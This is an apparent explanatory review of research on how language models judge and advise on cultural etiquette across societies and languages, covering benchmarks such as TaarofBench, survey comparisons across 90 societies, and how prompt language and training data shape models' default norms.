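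In the table, GPT-4o chose the Middle East and Africa in 35.8% of its wrong guesses, almost as often as it chose North America and Europe. A breakdown of the same errors by region of origin implies the opposite order, with 38.1% for the Middle East and Africa, so one of the two published tables probably has these figures swapped.

The figures in the last column also don't follow the formula that Dwivedi and colleagues give for the Bias For Region Score. Under that formula, the five regional scores would add up to 100% only for a model that did no better than chance. The published scores add up to about 100% for every model, and the breakdown by region of origin confirms that the scores are shares of the wrong guesses.

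All five models seldom guessed Latin America, which received between 0.5% and 5% of the wrong guesses. The wording of the question may have contributed. The options were "East Asia", "India", "Middle East", "South America" and "Europe", so a model had to assign an American tipping custom to Europe, a Kenyan greeting to the Middle East and a Cuban one to South America.

A model's lean toward one region in this task is weak evidence of the advice it would give, because a model that confuses two regions can get the same score as a model that prefers one of them. Gemma assigned 69% of the Western customs it misplaced to India and 72% of the Indian customs it misplaced to the West. These errors don't show that Gemma applies Indian manners by default, and in CultureLens a later Gemma model gave advice that fitted Anglophone norms.

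### Accuracy below a coin toss

Dwivedi and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each statement was acceptable or unacceptable in its region. The five models averaged between 40% and 44% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The reported numbers contain a clue. Alongside accuracy, the paper gives the F1 score, which combines two things: how many acceptable customs the model recognized, and how often it was right when it answered "acceptable". Let $TP$ be the number of acceptable customs that the model judged acceptable, $FP$ the unacceptable ones that it judged acceptable, and $FN$ the acceptable ones that it judged unacceptable. From the definition of F1 it follows that

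$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

True accuracy would also count the unacceptable customs that the model correctly rejected, in both the top and the bottom of the fraction on the left. The reported accuracies seem to leave all of these out, because they match the fraction without them. GPT-4o's F1 score of 0.59 gives 42%, and its reported accuracy is 42.3%. The other four models also match to within about a percentage point.

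Yet the models did give such answers. The paper prints all five models' answers for eight unacceptable customs, and GPT-4o rejected six of those customs. A scoring mistake is therefore the most likely explanation, though only the original code could confirm it.

The labels may also have lowered the models' scores. Many statements are prohibitions, such as "Don't bring non-halal items into a Muslim restaurant/home", which the collection labels as acceptable etiquette. GPT-4o and Llama answered "unacceptable". They may have been rating the advice itself, or they may have been rating the act of bringing the food, in which case their answer fit the custom but didn't match the label.

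Because of these problems, the scores of 40% to 44% don't show how well models judge etiquette. The regional comparison based on them is also doubtful. Dwivedi and colleagues report that most models did best on North America and Europe, but the regions differ by only a few points, and GPT-4o and Phi scored highest on India.

### One society and ninety

Tests with survey data don't require a single right answer, and models have done well on them when they cover a single society. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that language models outperformed nearly all individual people. Eriksson and colleagues cite similar evidence from their own group that models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most participants did.

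Their 2026 survey comparison extends this test to 90 societies, where the models did less well. They measured how far each respondent's ratings were from the average of the other respondents in the same society, and checked whether the model's ratings were closer. On average across societies, GPT-5.4 came closer than 46% of respondents, GPT-5 55%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 82%. These percentages varied widely between societies, and GPT-5.4's ranged from 2% to 92%.

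Outperforming an individual respondent is easier than it sounds, because respondents gave their own opinions and weren't trying to estimate anyone else's. Someone who likes singing on a bus may know that other passengers don't. A model that reproduces only the pattern common to most societies can be closer to the average than many people with strong or unusual opinions.

On the two measures that compare societies, the models did badly.

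| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Compression | Cross-cultural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Within a typical society, the models' estimates rose and fell with the survey averages from one scenario to the next. Across societies, the estimates varied less than half as much as the survey averages did and only weakly matched the pattern of differences. Depending on the model, the correlation across societies was below 0.3 in 49% to 66% of scenarios. At a correlation of 0.3, the estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies.

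Chance variation in the survey explains little of this. Perfect estimates would have correlated with the survey averages at about 0.90. Eriksson and colleagues still found cross-cultural accuracy of only 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers. Correcting the survey's spread for noise raised compression to between 0.47 and 0.54. The models also don't simply avoid extreme numbers, since their ratings across scenarios within a society spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey's.

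The wording of the prompt made little difference either. Compression stayed well below 1 when Eriksson and colleagues asked how appropriate a behaviour was without mentioning survey respondents, and when they used a scale from 0 to 100. Because the survey had mostly reached students, they also checked whether GPT-5 had been describing the general public instead. Naming university students in the prompt changed its estimates noticeably, but their correlation with the students' answers rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

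The results don't establish the cause. A model may have little information about most societies, or it may have information that it doesn't use when asked for a number. The results also don't show that people would do better. Nobody has asked ordinary people to estimate norms in 90 societies, and a respondent in Peru might estimate Finland's norms very poorly.

### Kissing, talking and changing norms

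The models did fairly well on some behaviours and were close to useless on others, and the averages combine the two. The figures below are GPT-5's cross-cultural accuracy for some of the 15 behaviours, each averaged over ten situations. Ordering the behaviours by accuracy gives much the same result for the other three models.

| Behaviour | Cross-cultural accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 |
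| Flirting | 0.58 |
| Cursing or swearing | 0.42 |
| Arguing | 0.16 |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 |
| Bargaining | 0.12 |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 |
| Talking | 0.07 |

The models distinguished societies more accurately on behaviours that people tend to object to as vulgar. The survey asked respondents whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, and accuracy rose with the share who chose "vulgar". This held after Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how much societies differed on each scenario, with partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. They noticed the pattern in GPT-5 and registered it as a prediction before testing the other three models, which makes it one of the firmer results in this literature. Objections that a behaviour was inconsiderate had no consistent relation to accuracy.

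Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write about vulgarity more explicitly. A travel guide to a conservative country will warn couples against kissing in public, but it's less likely to mention how people there feel about reading a newspaper in a restaurant. The explanation is plausible but provisional, since it rests on only 15 behaviours. If it's right, users will get the best answers about the taboos they most likely already know about.

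Norms also change, and most of the models could not tell in which direction. For 26 societies and 120 scenarios, a survey from 2000 to 2003 allows a comparison over twenty years. Assuming that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have given the right direction for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini did better, at 65%, but GPT-5 (52%), Claude Opus 4.6 (50%) and GPT-5.4 (46%) did worse. The two surveys sampled different people, so some of the measured change may not be real, but this affects all four models equally.

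### Are models more accurate about richer countries?

Models appear to judge etiquette more accurately for more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues compared models' errors for each society, after removing each model's general strictness or leniency, with the society's score on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. Across 85 societies, the correlations between error and development ranged from -0.52 to -0.77. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.60 points in the best-estimated society to 1.34 in the worst.

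However, ratings from more developed societies were also easier to estimate. Their profiles were usually closer to the average of the other societies, so a model that gave every society roughly the same profile would have fitted them better. Their ratings also covered a wider range, from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable. That probably made the models more accurate, because they exaggerate such contrasts and therefore make large errors for societies where people rate most things near the middle of the scale.

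When Eriksson and colleagues included both properties in the analysis, most of the relation with development disappeared. The coefficient for development fell from between -0.77 and -0.52 (the original correlations) to between -0.17 and +0.15, and was statistically significant only for GPT-5 and Gemini. This isn't conclusive, because development and the spread of ratings are too closely correlated (0.71) for the analysis to separate them cleanly.

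In the study's supplement, Eriksson and colleagues also measured how much of each society's departures from the average of all societies the four models reproduced, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full recovery). The models scored between 0.18 and 0.29 for the West, between 0.18 and 0.33 for Africa, and highest for Asia, at 0.26 to 0.44. The West should have scored highest if the models had much better information about what makes Western societies distinctive.

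Users in poorer countries get larger errors. This may be mainly because models lack information about almost every society, not just poorer ones, and apply a standard pattern that happens to fit richer societies better. Reducing the errors might require more text about rich countries such as Denmark as well as poor ones such as Malawi.

### Choosing the right behaviour and recommending it

In CultureLens, models were better at picking the right behaviour than at recommending it, even when the prompt named the country.

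| Model | Chose the documented behaviour | Wrote advice that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3% | 74.5% |

The scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Picking at random would be right half the time, while guessing doesn't help with written advice. The two models that graded the advice were also stricter than people. In a sample of answers from all conditions, human annotators judged 59% to match the norm, and the models only about 49%. If the models were just as strict when the prompt named the country, human grading would have produced a gap closer to 3 to 10 points than the 13 to 21 in the table.

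Some of the gap would very likely remain. When a model chose the right option, its advice for the same scenario matched the norm in 65% of cases for Llama, 69% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen. Models chose correctly but then gave advice that fell short in 17% to 27% of all scenarios, compared with 4% to 9% where they chose wrongly but then gave good advice.

Arif and colleagues examined 60 answers that the judges had marked as partially aligned. In 36 of them, the advice was accurate about the country but left out the documented behaviour. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, but didn't mention the documented norm that free time revolves around family. That answer would probably satisfy a visitor to Budapest, but it's of little use to someone who wants to know what their Hungarian in-laws expect. Another 14 answers offered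 the documented behaviour as one option among several, and only 8 recommended something else.

The models often had the relevant information. When the prompt also included a general value connected with the norm, Gemma put visiting family first. Across all scenarios with such a value, adding it to the country raised the share of matching advice by 8 to 13 percentage points. The value sentences sometimes echo the norm, which makes the task easier, but the gain was still 7 to 11 points when the two shared no meaningful words.

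Stating the true norm along with the country raised the share to between 93% and 96%. In 2024, Rao and colleagues also found that models scored lowest when given only the country, somewhat higher with a value and much higher with the rule. In both tests, models could usually apply a custom they had been told about but had more trouble recalling the relevant one from a country's name.

### Advice that breaks a norm

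*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) tried to get closer to real conversations, which don't come with a prepared question about one norm. It also separated two kinds of norm that earlier tests had mixed together. Some norms apply between people, such as leaving food on the plate, and a model can violate them by giving bad advice. Others apply to the conversation with the AI itself, such as the expectation, recorded for Canada, that one doesn't raise personal wealth or politics uninvited. A model can violate these by the way it talks to the user.

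The norms came from the NormAd collection. For each one, Cheng and colleagues created 40 prompts:

1. They took four kinds of request: for a recommendation, for a perspective, for an explanation, and for a piece of writing.
2. They combined each with five scenarios. In one, the user challenges or breaks the norm, and in another, the model needs to be aware of it. Two more concern the model's own manner, and in the last the norm is irrelevant.
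3. They wrote each prompt with and without the country's name.

One language model then picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the reply violated them. A reply that told a guest to finish everything to be polite would violate the Egyptian custom. The same advice for a restaurant might not, since the norm concerns a host's hospitality.

| Model | Norms between people, no country | Norms between people, country named | Norms for the AI, no country | Norms for the AI, country named |
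|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

In Cheng and colleagues' study, naming the country helped Gemini with norms between people but made almost no difference otherwise. In CultureLens, it helped every model a great deal. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies count different things. In CultureLens, a reply fell short if it left out the documented behaviour. For norms between people, Cheng and colleagues counted a violation only if the reply encouraged, validated or justified breaking the norm. By that standard, Gemma's reply about the weekend in Hungary would pass with or without the country's name. A model that never recommended anything specific would also do well, even though its advice wouldn't help a guest.

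All three models violated norms less often for Western countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden than for China or South Korea. The rates themselves deserve less weight. They don't show how often models violate norms in ordinary use, because some prompts deliberately invited a violation. Each model also answered each prompt only once, in mid-2025. Cheng and colleagues present the results as a demonstration, and no human experts had checked the judgments.

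Most of these tests used general-purpose models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety and cultural sensitivity, adds 27 models built for nine countries, including France, India, Indonesia, Japan and Türkiye. These countries were chosen for their active local model development, to test whether training on a region's language brings cultural awareness or only fluency.

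## Does answering in the local language bring local politeness?

Naming a country in an English prompt gives a model only a rough picture of that country's norms. Many users never name one, because they write in their own language and may expect the reply to follow local manners. Someone who asks in Persian how to turn down a dinner invitation probably wants a refusal that Persian speakers would consider polite. Researchers have trouble checking whether the model provides one, because any scoring rule has to specify what a polite reply does, and linguists disagree about that.

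### What makes a reply polite?

The best-known theory comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who first published it in 1978. They argued that everyone has "face", a public self-image with two sides. One side is the wish to be liked and the other is the wish to be left alone. Many ordinary acts threaten one of these wishes. A request limits the hearer's freedom, and a refusal can suggest that the speaker doesn't care much for the hearer. Politeness, in this theory, is the effort people make to soften such threats. Brown and Levinson estimated the size of a threat by adding three quantities:

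$$W = D + P + R$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between the two people, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R$ is how big an imposition the act is considered in their culture. Asking to borrow a friend's pen takes hardly any softening, while asking a company director for a week off in the busiest month takes a lot.

Brown and Levinson meant the theory to apply everywhere, but in the late 1980s the linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide objected that it fits Japanese badly. Matsumoto pointed out that even to say "Today is Saturday", which threatens nobody's face, a Japanese speaker has to choose a verb form that shows how they stand in relation to the hearer. Her other example was *yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, a phrase people use on first meeting to ask the other person to treat them well. Under face theory, this request would count as an imposition, but in Japan it is courteous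 because the speaker takes the humbler position of someone who depends on the other's goodwill. Ide described this kind of politeness as discernment (*wakimae*), in which speakers recognize their place in a relationship and use the forms that go with it.

| | Brown and Levinson | Matsumoto and Ide |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a senior colleague for help | The speaker softens the request more if the favour is large | The speaker uses respectful forms even if the favour is tiny, and asking can itself honour the colleague |
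| Refusing a senior colleague's invitation | Thanks, regret and a good excuse protect the colleague's wish to be liked | A kind excuse in the wrong verb form is still rude |

The two accounts overlap. Brown and Levinson treated honorifics, the word forms that show respect, as another way to soften an imposition, and Japanese speakers sometimes switch forms during a conversation to sound closer or more distant. But a scorer using face theory would look for thanks, apologies and hedges, while one using the Japanese objection would start with the verb endings.

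*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a Japanese politeness test. In the first task, the model completes a sentence for a speaker such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. The wrong options mean the same as the right one but have the wrong level of formality. In another task, the model completes a refusal, and the wrong options include direct refusals that are grammatically correct.

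Language models can misjudge such forms. *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, reports that models grading Korean replies confused *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, two neighbouring speech levels with different sentence endings. The models agreed with human graders on 69% of honorific classifications, and a simple check of the endings raised agreement to 94%. Without such a check, a model grading Korean replies for politeness may miss differences that a Korean listener would notice at once.

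A model that drafts in English and then translates has a related problem, since English doesn't require speakers to mark respect in this way. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) had models write English paragraphs about invented subjects and then translate them into Hindi and Bengali. In those languages, the choice of pronoun and verb shows whether the writer is being respectful, so the model had to make a choice that the English text left open.

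### Offering a free taxi ride

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean their offers and refusals literally. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver in Iran at the end of a ride.

1. The driver says, "Be my guest this time." Taken literally, the ride is free. As taarof, the line is a show of generosity, and the driver still expects the fare.
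2. The passenger answers, "No, I couldn't possibly." This acknowledges the generosity without taking advantage of it.
3. The passenger goes on, "Please, let me pay for your service." The passenger is now insisting, and the wording makes payment sound like a favour that the driver would be granting.

The driver may refuse again before taking the money, and the passenger should insist again. A foreign passenger who answered "That's very kind, thank you so much!" would sound polite in English but leave without paying.

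But refusing isn't always right. If an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, declining could seem disrespectful. If a host has offered chocolate several times and says they won't take no for an answer, the guest should accept a piece even if they don't intend to eat it. People have to judge from the situation whether to accept or refuse.

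Both theories explain part of this. The passenger's refusal protects the driver from a real loss and the passenger from a debt, which fits Brown and Levinson. Other cases depend on rank. When a professor points a student to the better chair, the student should leave it for the professor, because the professor is senior. Neither theory specifies how many times a visitor should refuse.

### Testing models on taarof

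Gohari Sadr and colleagues built the TaarofBench benchmark from 30 types of taarof found in academic and cultural references. They wrote role-play scenarios, each with an expected response, and used GPT-4 to generate variations. Five native speakers reviewed the resulting 450 scenarios. About 70% of them call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. The model being tested plays one character and replies to a line from the other. GPT-4 then judges whether the reply meets the expectation, and its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 50.

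The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of that Llama model with extra training on Persian text. They also gave 30 scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

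In situations that called for taarof, the models scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers and no better than people from outside Iran. Their good scores in the last column are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because a model that always replied directly would be right whenever directness was right, even if it never recognized taarof. The human groups were small. Native speakers also missed the expected response almost one time in five, so some of the expectations are probably open to dispute.

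In the taarof scenarios, the models did best on gifts and worst on requests and compliments. Gifts were the hardest topic in NormAd, but a taarof scenario about a gift may require only a modest first refusal. Gohari Sadr and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also include such refusals, so they probably appear in many sources in the models' training data.

An ordinary politeness measure missed most of these failures. Polite-Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by politeness, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met the taarof expectation. If both figures cover the same replies, at least 42.8% of the replies were rated polite but broke the norm. In one example, a co-worker offers to share lunch and the model answers, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The reply is warm but leaves out the initial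 refusal expected in Iran.

Some replies met the expectation but justified it with gender stereotypes. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner, writing that the man customarily covers the meal. It also declined a female co-worker's lunch because, it wrote, men and women in Iran shouldn't share food. The taarof rule in both scenarios is the same for men and women. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. Yes-or-no scoring counts stereotyped replies as correct if the behaviour is right, so even the low scores above may overstate how well the models understood taarof.

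### The effect of Persian prompts and further training

When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, every model improved. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, Llama 3 almost 13 and Dorna 11. Even DeepSeek remained 13 points below native speakers. By contrast, removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the three larger models, which had apparently been making little use of the country's name.

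One plausible reason is that taarof relies heavily on stock phrases. A model trained on Persian conversations will have seen these phrases follow offers many times, and it can produce them without a general understanding of Iranian manners. Dorna's result complicates this explanation. Despite its extra training on Persian, it scored 40.7% in English, no higher than the ordinary Llama model, and it gained the least from Persian prompts.

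The researchers then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3 8B. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing and didn't split variations of the same scenario between the training and test sets, so that the test wouldn't contain near copies of the training material. They compared three methods. The first put 12 worked examples in the prompt. The second, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate good replies. The third, direct preference optimization, trained it on pairs of replies to favour the better one.

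| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After preference optimization | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The gains of 21.8% and 42.3% reported in the paper's abstract are percentage points, and preference optimization more than doubled the model's score. The model also improved where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. The 12 examples did almost as well as supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the model could already produce indirect replies and mainly needed a cue that the situation called for them.

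These gains may not carry over fully to real conversations. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4 accepts. The training and test scenarios also came from the same list of taarof types. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach a small model a well-documented practice, but most everyday norms have no such list.

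### Sixteen societies in their own languages

The gains from Persian prompts fit a common belief that a model learns a society's manners along with its language. Eriksson and colleagues tested this belief more broadly. They asked the four commercial models about 30 of their 150 scenarios in 16 societies, including Rwanda, Japan, Poland and Mexico, using the languages of the original survey. The prompts still named the society, so the language was an additional clue.

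| Model | Cross-cultural accuracy, English | Cross-cultural accuracy, local language | Compression, English | Compression, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Cross-cultural accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.12, a real but modest improvement on a poor start. The average error within a society fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale five points wide, and for at least three of the models that drop could be due to chance. Compression eased much more, with the spread between societies doubling for Claude Opus 4.6, although societies still looked too alike.

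A wider spread helps only if it puts the right societies further apart. Suppose a model gives slightly higher ratings in German than in Turkish, whatever it is rating. Germany and Turkey will then look more different from each other, even if the model has no information about either. Eriksson and colleagues separated this effect from real knowledge with a crossed test on Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey:

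1. They asked about all four countries in English.
2. They asked about all four in Portuguese, then all four in German, in Chinese and in Turkish.
3. They asked about each country in its own language.

In the second step, any general effect a language has on the ratings applies to all four countries. Extra spread that appears only in the third step therefore comes from using different languages for different countries.

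To see whether the extra spread pointed the right way, they calculated the slope of the model's estimates on the survey averages. With $E_c$ and $M_c$ again standing for the estimate and the survey average for society $c$, the slope for one scenario is

$$b=\frac{\sum_c (E_c-\bar{E})(M_c-\bar{M})}{\sum_c (M_c-\bar{M})^2}=r\times\text{compression}$$

A slope of 1 means that, on average, the estimates recover the measured differences in full, and a slope of 0 means that they recover none of them. In the earlier invented example, both models had a compression of 0.5, but their slopes would be 0.5 and 0.25 because the second model put the places in the wrong order. If compression doubles and the slope stays the same, the correlation has halved, and the estimates recover no more of the measured differences than before. The figures below combine 28 scenarios, and the compression figures count only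 spread that recurred when the researchers asked twice.

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, own language | Slope, English | Slope, own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Claude's spread nearly doubled while its slope barely moved, so the added differences between countries had little to do with the real ones. The slope rose for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but neither rise was larger than its standard error, so both could easily be chance. GPT-5 became slightly worse. For GPT-5.4, asking about all four countries in a single language other than English added no spread on average. The whole increase in its spread came from asking about each country in a different language, as we would expect if the languages themselves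 were shifting the ratings.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an even cleaner comparison. People in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation can't explain a difference between their averages. When a researcher asks a model about both countries in Arabic, only the country's name changes, so any difference between the model's estimates comes from what it associates with each country.

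None of the four models reproduced the measured difference. Across scenarios, the slopes were between -0.02 and 0.10 in English and between -0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. This is only one pair of countries, and the survey didn't ask about kissing in Saudi Arabia, so the comparison leaves out the behaviour that models had judged most accurately. Still, the result suggests that language is a limited clue to local norms. A user writing in Arabic could be in Algiers or Riyadh, and the models here did no better when the prompt specified the location.

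### Language against a named country

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared the two clues directly. They asked ten models 63 questions from two surveys of broad values, using 11 languages that they matched to countries. Some prompts asked for the perspective of "a human" and others for that of, say, a Turkish person. The models' answers had the following average correlations with people's answers across countries.

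| Prompt | Hofstede survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The averages for all ten models came in this order on both surveys. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a country did, but much of that change was unrelated to how people in those countries differ. When the models answered in Chinese without a named country, their answers on the World Values Survey correlated at 0.81 with those of German respondents and at only 0.38 with those of Chinese respondents.

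The last two rows conflict with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that using the local language as well as naming the country helped a little. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked about broad values such as the importance of religion. Either difference could explain the conflict. Eriksson and colleagues' finding is the better guide for questions about manners put to recent models.

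Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether a model's answers reflect differences between nations when only the language of the prompt indicates the country. They asked GPT-4o mini, in the languages of two international surveys, how justifiable 13 acts are, including avoiding a fare on public transport and divorce. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of questionnaires in each language, so Switzerland's score is about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

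The model's answers varied by language, but the variation didn't match the differences between countries found in surveys. Its answers were closest to people's in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also put Western countries closer to the rest of the world than the surveys did. Its ratings of fare-dodging, tax cheating and similar acts were almost equally severe in every language, and more severe than people's. On sexual and medical questions, its answers clustered near the range of answers from Western countries.

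Part of this result follows from the method. The questionnaires for Mexico, Peru and Argentina were in Spanish only, so any model's answers for the three countries would be identical. But the method fairly reflects what happens when a user writes in Spanish without mentioning a country. The loss of differences between countries that don't share a language is the stronger finding, although it comes from a single small model.

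Different models can also respond to the same language in opposite ways. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts stated the user's country either in English or in the local language. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Switching to the local language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.14 points towards the group and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.14 points towards the individual. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. The shifts are small and the scoring models agreed only moderately, so the directions are uncertain. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a language brings one set of local values with it.

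Persian may have helped so much with taarof because of the test format. In TaarofBench the model speaks as a character in a conversation, while in the survey tests it gives a number. A model might learn how Iranians answer an offer without being able to estimate how acceptable they find singing on a bus. Another possible reason is that Persian is associated with far fewer countries than Arabic or Spanish. Nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same norms, so these explanations remain guesses. If they are right, a model would deserve more trust when it drafts a reply in the local language than when it describes local opinion.

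### How Claude's tone changes with language

Researchers wrote the prompts for all of these tests. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead examined 309,815 real conversations in which users gave the company's model, Claude, a subjective task. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude versions and the 20 most common languages on Claude's website.

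An earlier study had found 3,307 values in Claude's responses, which Anthropic grouped into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. Anthropic used a statistical method to find values that tended to appear together, and reduced the list to four axes, each running between two groups of values. For example, a response that shows encouragement often shows warmth too, and less often shows rigour.

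| Axis | What the two ends mean | Language examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating the user, or guarding against harm | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouraging the user, or stressing accuracy | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
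| Candour or execution | Admitting uncertainty, or giving a polished answer | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Claude's answers differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

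The comparison controls for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. This makes the extra warmth in Hindi more likely to come from the language of the conversation, and less likely to come from Hindi speakers asking for more personal advice or writing more warmly themselves. The controls are imperfect because Claude also assigned the labels for task, topic and user values. The four axes together also capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values.

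The study can't show whether the shifts match what speakers of each language find polite. No Hindi or Arabic speakers judged the replies, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know what variation they want. Warmth is also a poor measure of politeness. Llama cheerfully accepted a co-worker's lunch, which was warm but broke the rules of taarof. A joke that pleases a friend in Cairo could offend an older stranger there, but the study would count both conversations towards the same average for Arabic.

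The labels may also distort the results. Claude might count a routine Arabic courtesy as special warmth, much as Polite-Guard counted a friendly thank-you as good manners. Some of the measured difference would then come from how Claude reads the languages. To help separate these possibilities, researchers could show Hindi speakers a warm reply and a rigorous reply to the same request, tell them who is writing to whom, and ask which is ruder.

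## Where in training does the default come from?

Anthropic doesn't know which properties of its training data make Claude warmer in Hindi than in Russian, though it suggests that the amount and type of text in each language may both matter. The cause of the American default is similarly unclear. Researchers have measured training data and model outputs, and some have compared models before and after a stage of training. Very few have changed the training data and measured the effect on a model's norms, which is the most direct way to tell one cause from another.

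### Who writes the text

Pretraining text comes largely from the web, and estimates of each language's share of the web differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports that 49.5% of websites used English in August 2026, and about 6% each used Spanish and German. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts webpages instead, and puts English at about 20% and Chinese at 19%. The Chinese share falls below 3% when only the million most visited sites are counted, so the estimate depends heavily on which pages a survey covers.

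The collections used for training lean further towards English. FineWeb and FineWeb2 are public collections drawn from the web archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that FineWeb, which is in English, has over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that FineWeb2, which covers other languages, has over 3 trillion words. At a typical three quarters of a word per token, there is three to four times as much English as all other languages combined. Some developers used an even higher share of English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites shares of about 93% for GPT-3 (2020) and 90% for Llama 2 (2023).

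The amount of text also varies among the other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) lists about 589 billion words of Russian and 60 billion of Indonesian, although Indonesia has roughly twice as many people as Russia.

A web page's country is harder to identify than its language. In Common Crawl's archives for early 2026, sites with European country codes in their addresses supplied 29.7% of the pages, Asian ones 8.9% and African ones 0.6%. North American codes supplied only 1.6% because American sites mostly use .com. Addresses ending in .com or .net account for another 45% of pages, and they don't show which continent a site comes from. *AboutMe* (2024) instead located English-language sites by the place names on their "about" pages. The most frequent country was the United States, followed by the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia.

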